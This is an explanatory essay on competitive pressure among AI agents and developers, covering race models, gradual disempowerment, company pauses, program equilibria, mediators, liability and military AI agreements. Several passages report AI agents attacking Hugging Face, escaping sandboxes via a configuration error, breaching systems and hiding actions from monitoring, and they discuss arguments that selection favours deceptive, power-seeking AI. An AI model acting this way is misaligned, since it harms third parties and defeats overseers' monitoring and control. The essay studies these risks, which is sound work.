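In the extreme case, every team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If one team has a skill of 0.7, the other has 0.4, and both know this, the leader can take precautions of up to 0.3 and still beat a rival that takes none. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the two teams were equally skilled, neither would take any precautions. With the same skills as before but less hostility, so that each team valued a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, the leader could raise its precautions to 0.6, because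 the other team would rather lose to a fairly safe AI than win with a dangerous one.

Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. Suppose skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two hostile teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, each take precautions of 0.5. If they know both skills, the leader's precautions equal its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Adding teams also increases the danger. Five teams that know nobody's skill each take precautions of 0.2.

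In this race, knowledge about skill increases the danger. Knowing whether a rival still takes precautions could reduce it, as in the repeated game, but the race is run only once and the winner takes everything. Few contests between firms are like that, since a firm that loses customers today can usually try again tomorrow.

### Selection without a decision

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people could lose control even if no manager weighs human review against speed. In his account, AI systems vary, firms copy the ones that work best, and the firms that use AI best take over the market. He expects this process, over time, to favour systems that reach their goals with little human intervention, deceive people and seek power. He and his co-authors add in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a system may spread because it is harder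 to switch off.

How fast competition would push humans out of decisions depends on whether firms without human review outgrow their competitors or their competitors copy them. If firms without review started with 1 per cent of a market and grew 10 per cent a year faster than the others, they would need about 48 years to reach half of it. Imitation could be much quicker, because a manager can copy a competitor's settings in an afternoon.

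Selection can also favour review. If accidents bankrupted one in ten of the firms without review every year, the survivors' faster growth wouldn't make up for the loss (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99), and the share held by firms without review would slowly shrink. But bankruptcy removes only firms that are hurt by their own accidents, so a firm whose agents mostly harm other people can keep growing.

The analogy with nature is also imperfect because people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and most buyers want an agent that does what they ask. But buyers can select only for what they can see. In Project Deal, owners barely noticed whether they had the better bargaining agent, and they would presumably be even less likely to notice if an agent misled a supplier.

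### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to take some account of what they want. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, the government has less reason to do so, even if people keep the vote.

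Competition could cause people as a whole to lose influence over what firms and governments do, even if there were no accidents and every agent followed its instructions perfectly. Liability would not prevent this, because no single decision to replace a worker or an official causes an identifiable harm.

The argument is also hard to test because it covers far more than contests between agents. Owners and voters would still have legal power, and they could use AI advisers to exercise it better than they do now. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also slow enough for people to notice and resist, although the researchers worry that by then people would have less economic and political power to do so.

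### Contests that the faster side doesn't win

These arguments hold only if speed or autonomy brings a real advantage. It clearly does in share trading and missile defence. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters once the researchers made it write at human pace. But the court sets the pace of a lawsuit, however quickly one side's agent drafts its papers. The outcome of a long war depends on how many shells and soldiers each side can replace, and a government that attacks on a machine's advice may lose the allies that supply it. If dropping review gains a side only 0.5, doing so is worthwhile only when *a* is below 0.5.

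Unreliable agents also lose contests for their owners. Knight Capital merged with a competitor within a year of its program's runaway trades. As agents improve, *a* will fall and this protection will weaken, but if *x* falls too, the trap does less harm. With *a* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.3, both sides drop review and still get 4.6. The trap is more worrying if *a* falls while *x* stays high, because the agent is then safe for its owner but not for everyone else.

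Leaders may refuse to give up authority even when delegating would give them an advantage. Soviet planners kept officers in the Perimeter system even during an arms race. Mazarr doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely, but he also points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain problems leave the thinking to a model. A president could formally keep the decision but do little more than approve what the agent proposes.

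Governments can also slow down everyone at once. When an American exchange halts trading in a share, it stops every trader, so nobody loses by obeying. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. In the game, a rule that made both sides keep their reviewers would be worth 4 to each side.

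### Is competition behind the growing autonomy?

Agents became more autonomous in 2025 and 2026. Amazon let its assistant respond to competitors' prices while sellers sleep, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that users no longer have to approve most commands, and the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it.

Not all of these changes are evidence that competition pushes people out of decisions. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper, and only the speed advantage depends on having a rival. A shopkeeper without competitors would also like to stop approving price changes late at night. Claude Code's users had grown tired of approving commands, which would have happened in a monopoly too. To separate the causes, researchers could compare competitive decisions, such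 as pricing, with internal paperwork at the same firm, and see whether people stop making the competitive decisions sooner.

The military evidence is more direct, because the doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason complete autonomy may become necessary. But that passage describes a possible future, so it is better evidence of pressure toward autonomy than evidence that people have already lost control.

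### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies offer another test, because they race each other and have had strong reasons to slow down. Their pauses concern how they train models, not who approves an agent's actions, but both kinds of precaution take time that a rival can use. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If nobody could resist that pressure, no company would have paused without its rivals.

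After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first cut off research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it then stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, though smaller runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

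That second pause ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked internet access, had made teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

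The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while on its own, but not that it will do so for other people's sake, because the incidents had also made carelessness riskier for OpenAI itself (a higher *a* in the game). The company has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced voluntary measures that included postponing the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. According to Amodei, no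 incident forced the delay, although the company's models had breached three organisations' systems during tests earlier in the year. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

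Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls Anthropic's six-week pause very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would have given up half. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because a later release may cost Anthropic sales while its research continues almost as before.

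Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues, sceptically, that only Anthropic knows when the training was supposed to start and will decide when its precautions are good enough. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the author believes that Anthropic postponed something.

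Anthropic also had its own reasons to wait. A thief who copied the weights could give a rival the results of years of research, so the company's motive for protecting them is partly commercial. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. This fits Armstrong and his colleagues' result that a leader can use its lead to take precautions. A long pause by a company that was clearly behind would be much stronger evidence against the competitive argument.

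### Can competition favour precautions?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", but thinks a "race to the top" can counteract it. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Because skilled researchers are scarce, competing to hire them could make companies more cautious, even though competing for customers pushes them to move faster.

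One recent commitment did spread from one company to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators slow a company down much less than a long pause would, so this example doesn't show that rivals would match a precaution that would slow them down more.

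In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a general slowdown within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios column that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). A company under pressure from competitors to drop review would ask for a rule that binds everyone, because it can't safely slow down for long by itself. But a company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would ask for the same rule, so its motive isn't clear from the request alone.

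### Rivalry between states

Governments have shown less interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything will estimate the gain from being faster at far above 3, and by that estimate almost no expected accident is large enough to make review worthwhile.

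A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, distinguishes four outcomes of a race between two players. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other side tries to catch up. According to the preprint, the race in the last case ends when the side that is behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when it gets fewer chips. The review game works the same way. If A expects *a* to be 4 and B expects it to be 1, A keeps review and B doesn't. B would keep it only if it expected a loss of at least 3 from its own agents.

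## What could keep contests between agents within limits?

In the game about dropping human review, two rivals end up with a payoff of 1 each, although both could have had 5. Both would gain by promising to keep their reviewers, if each could rely on the other's promise. The owners could build such a promise into their agents, or a court could penalize whoever breaks it. Rival states have no such court and would have to reach an agreement themselves. In every case, somebody has to be able to tell what an agent will do or who is responsible for what it did.

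### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 result on programs that read each other's code shows how such a promise can hold. Each owner submits a program instead of a decision. Suppose both owners in the review game submit this rule:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, keep review. Otherwise, drop it.*

Suppose A and B both run a program that keeps review if the other side's program is identical and drops it otherwise. Both then keep review and earn 5 each. If B's owner switches to any other program, A's program drops review. B then gets 1 if it drops review too and −1 if it doesn't, so B's owner can't gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

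The rule itself dates back to the 1980s, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) summarises a more general result that Tennenholtz also proved, that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile rival. Each side can guarantee itself 1 in the review game, so the programs could also sustain a lopsided deal in which B always keeps review and A drops it half the time, with average payoffs of 6 for A and 2 for B. Reading code can therefore prevent cheating, but it doesn't determine how the two sides share the gain. Both sides dropping review also remains an equilibrium.

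The test for identical code fails when one program has an extra space or a security patch that the other lacks, even if both would have behaved the same way. Firms that buy agents from different developers would never pass it.

A more tolerant program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will keep review when the two meet. If it finds a proof it keeps review, and otherwise it drops it, so no rival can exploit it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that when two such programs meet, both keep review if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs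 keep review would lead both to find it and keep review, so the theorem's condition holds and such a proof exists.

The same logic can also backfire. A friendlier-sounding program keeps review unless it finds a proof that the other will drop it. Two copies of this program both drop review, because a proof that they will drop it leads them to do so. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that when the friendly program meets the cautious one, the friendly program keeps review and the cautious one drops it and takes advantage. They had to prove this with theorems about the programs because running the search for proofs would be impractical, as it would be for a real agent.

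Rivals will also rarely see each other's full code. When Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs only partial information about each other, the programs generally cooperated more when they had more information. Cooperation is good for the owners but not always for everyone else, because pricing agents could use the same techniques to keep prices high.

### Language models as readers of code

A language model can judge a rival's program without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and names that hinted at what the code did, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled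 every name in the code. However, a dishonest rival would look for the kind of program that the model misjudges.

The researchers then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each match, the agents could read the opponent's program and rewrite their own. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones, agents that maximised their own score took over.

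Reading code may not explain much of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later. Each match lasted ten rounds, so they could also rely on ordinary retaliation.

All these results assume that a rival runs the code it shows. Two firms could let a marketplace run both programs, but then they would have to trust the marketplace. Agents built on language models are also hard to inspect, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a rule. The battery game showed that reading only the written prompt would not be enough.

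### Making conflict less costly

Rivals who can make binding promises may still disagree about what to promise. If each of two states expects the other to back down in a crisis, neither will agree to let a coin toss decide who does. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this in 2022, called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals change their agents' instructions so that, however the contest turns out, no side does worse than it would have under the old instructions. They can agree to this without predicting who would have won.

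Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same strait, and each has an agent that can stand firm or back down. The payoffs, with A's listed first, come from an example in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

| What the agents choose | Old payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A stands firm, B backs down | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
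| A backs down, B stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both back down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option that B would never choose on its own, leaving the strait altogether, which is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. Under the new instructions, B leaves whenever at least one agent has backed down, and A pays for it. For example, if A stood firm and B backed down, A pays 3 and keeps 5. If both stood firm, a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance that the states clash, and otherwise both back down.

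Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. An agent therefore gains half as much as before by standing firm against a rival that backs down, and loses half as much by standing firm against one that doesn't. The ratio of gain to loss is unchanged, so the agent should make the same choices.

Making a clash less damaging, without the other changes, could leave both states worse off. If they raised the payoff from a clash from −9 to −2 and left the other payoffs as they were, then in the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each agent would stand firm 40 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent. Each state's average payoff would fall from 2.7 to 2.2. With the full set of changes, the average payoff would instead rise to 3.8.

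This works only if the states keep some unpleasant promises. A must pay after B has already left. If both agents stand firm, the states must go through with a lottery that may end in a clash, even though they could still call the clash off. Agents that expected their states to call it off would stand firm more often. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), by the same two researchers, looks at commitments that others can verify afterwards. A payment is easy to verify, but a lottery is not unless both sides can watch the draw.

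Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest a way to avoid the clash entirely. Suppose B cannot leave the strait. The two states sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both agents stand firm. If both do, the states settle peacefully and pay the outsider. The payment is as bad for them as a clash would have been, so their agents have no reason to become bolder. If each agent stands firm one time in six, the contract is worth about 0.67, which the buyer pays up front and the states share. Firms might be able to do this, but it is hard to see how a buyer could make a state pay an amount that hurts as much as a war.

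Players can also disagree about which safe improvement to choose, which is a milder form of the original disagreement. In tests on random games, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder for players to agree on one, because a payment that helps one player costs the other.

### Mediators and contracts

Both sides could hand the decision to a mediator, a third party that acts for everyone who accepts it, instead of binding their own agents. In the review game, the mediator could announce that it will keep review for both sides if both sign up, and drop review for a side that signs up alone. Signing up is then never worse than staying out, whatever the rival does, because each side gets 5 if both sign up, and a side that signs up alone gets the same as it would by dropping review itself.

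*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea and several alternatives with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The agents proposed and then voted on rules for a mediator, or contracts under which they would pay each other for certain actions. In the table, 0 per cent is what the agents would earn if nobody cooperated and 100 per cent is what they would earn if everybody did.

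| Arrangement | Average share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| A single round with no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, each of these arrangements except the single round can sustain full cooperation, but the models were much better at using some than others. When the researchers simulated owners switching to the more successful models, the share rose to nearly 100 per cent with a mediator, with a contract and with repeated rounds.

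Agents that cooperated under contracts earned unequal shares. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off earned 114 per cent, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent. The contracts were also enforced automatically, whereas a real one needs a court or a platform that holds the money.

A platform could step in earlier, when owners choose their agents. *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two firms whose agents negotiate a contract. The second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. In this example, banning the tool raises the firms' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But the first firm gets the whole increase, and the second firm's payoff falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85. The second firm would therefore have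 reason to resist the ban unless somebody compensated it.

Mediators can also run cartels, as landlords' shared pricing software allegedly did. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out when even a mediator that can punish defectors cannot change the outcome. Each player must be able to guarantee itself its equilibrium payoff, and every other outcome must have a lower total payoff. The earlier market, in which two sellers charge 10 or 6, meets the first condition because each seller can guarantee itself 3 by charging 6. It fails the second because the sellers earn 10 in total if both charge 10 but 6 if both charge 6. A fine of slightly more than 2 on any seller that charges 10 would bring the higher total below 6, and no mediator could then hold the cartel together. To set such a fine, a regulator would have to know which price is competitive, which is much harder in a real market.

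### Making owners answer for their agents

Unlike a mediator, liability can be imposed without the owners' agreement. As the review game showed, liability preserves human review only if victims recover a large enough share of their losses.

Lawmakers have started to make it easier to hold people and companies liable for harm caused by AI systems. Since January 2026, a California law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products treats software as a product, so someone injured by faulty software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive in national law. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as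 the extra money customers pay when two pricing agents keep prices high.

A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint worries that the law may now go too far when pricing agents collude without being told to. If owners were liable whenever their agents' prices stayed high, a shop could be penalized for reading public prices and responding to them. But hardly any owners would be liable under a rule that covered only collusion they had asked for.

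Victims also need to know whom to sue. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh has never given their own name. Developers could keep records of which agent took which action and for whom, and agents could carry a digital signature registered to their principal.

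Financial markets already have identification rules for automated agents. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to mark orders that come from an algorithm and to identify both the algorithm and the person responsible for it. An exchange can enforce this by rejecting unmarked orders. But hackers won't identify themselves, and a covert influence campaign depends on hiding who runs it. Identification is therefore much more useful in a marketplace, where honest participants can refuse to deal with unknown agents.

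The same rules require firms to test their algorithms so that they don't contribute to disorderly trading, and require exchanges to provide a place to do it. Testing each agent alone would have missed the Amazon booksellers' problem, because both programs did what their owners had told them to. But when agents are tested together, the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an update to one agent means testing 19 pairs again. Results for small groups also may not carry over to larger ones, as Lee's pricing experiment with mixed models showed.

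Testers also have to decide what counts as a good result. The agents that made peace on a shared machine would pass a test for avoiding conflict, even though some of them gave up their owners' tasks to do so.

### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify this and did not cover conventional weapons.

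Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. They meet under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. The members gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a ban, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

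The United States and China announced in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". The shared wording doesn't define an incident. In a speech that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being set up, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

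A warning through this channel would be most convincing if it came before the other side had noticed anything, because a state planning an attack would keep quiet. But a government can only report what it has discovered itself. The channel would also be too slow for agents that retaliate within a minute, unless a second rule made them wait, as a circuit breaker pauses trading on an exchange.

Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November, at least by Bessent's account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he said no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. The second version is much weaker, since it might not cover a single drone strike. Either version might allow a general to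 approve a day's operations in the morning and let agents choose the targets.

The leaders put none of this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions humans must make.

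### What a rival state can check

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a launcher waits for a person's approval before firing. Launchers with and without that requirement may look identical, and a software update could add or remove it overnight. Inspectors could read the code, but they would learn military secrets and still not know whether the same code would be running after they left. A physical switch that a person has to turn would be easier to inspect, though a determined state could later bypass it.

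A very fast reply can still reveal that no human approved it, but a slow reply doesn't prove that a human did, because the owner can tell a program to wait.

Some promises may last without much checking, as in the version of the review game where believable assurances could be enough. Decisions to use nuclear weapons may be close to this case, because a state that automates them could destroy itself over a false alarm. Missile defence looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives, and each side has a strong reason to automate firing, whatever it has promised. Rivals might do better to agree on things they can observe, such as how far apart their ships and drones must stay, which would also give people on both sides more time to decide.
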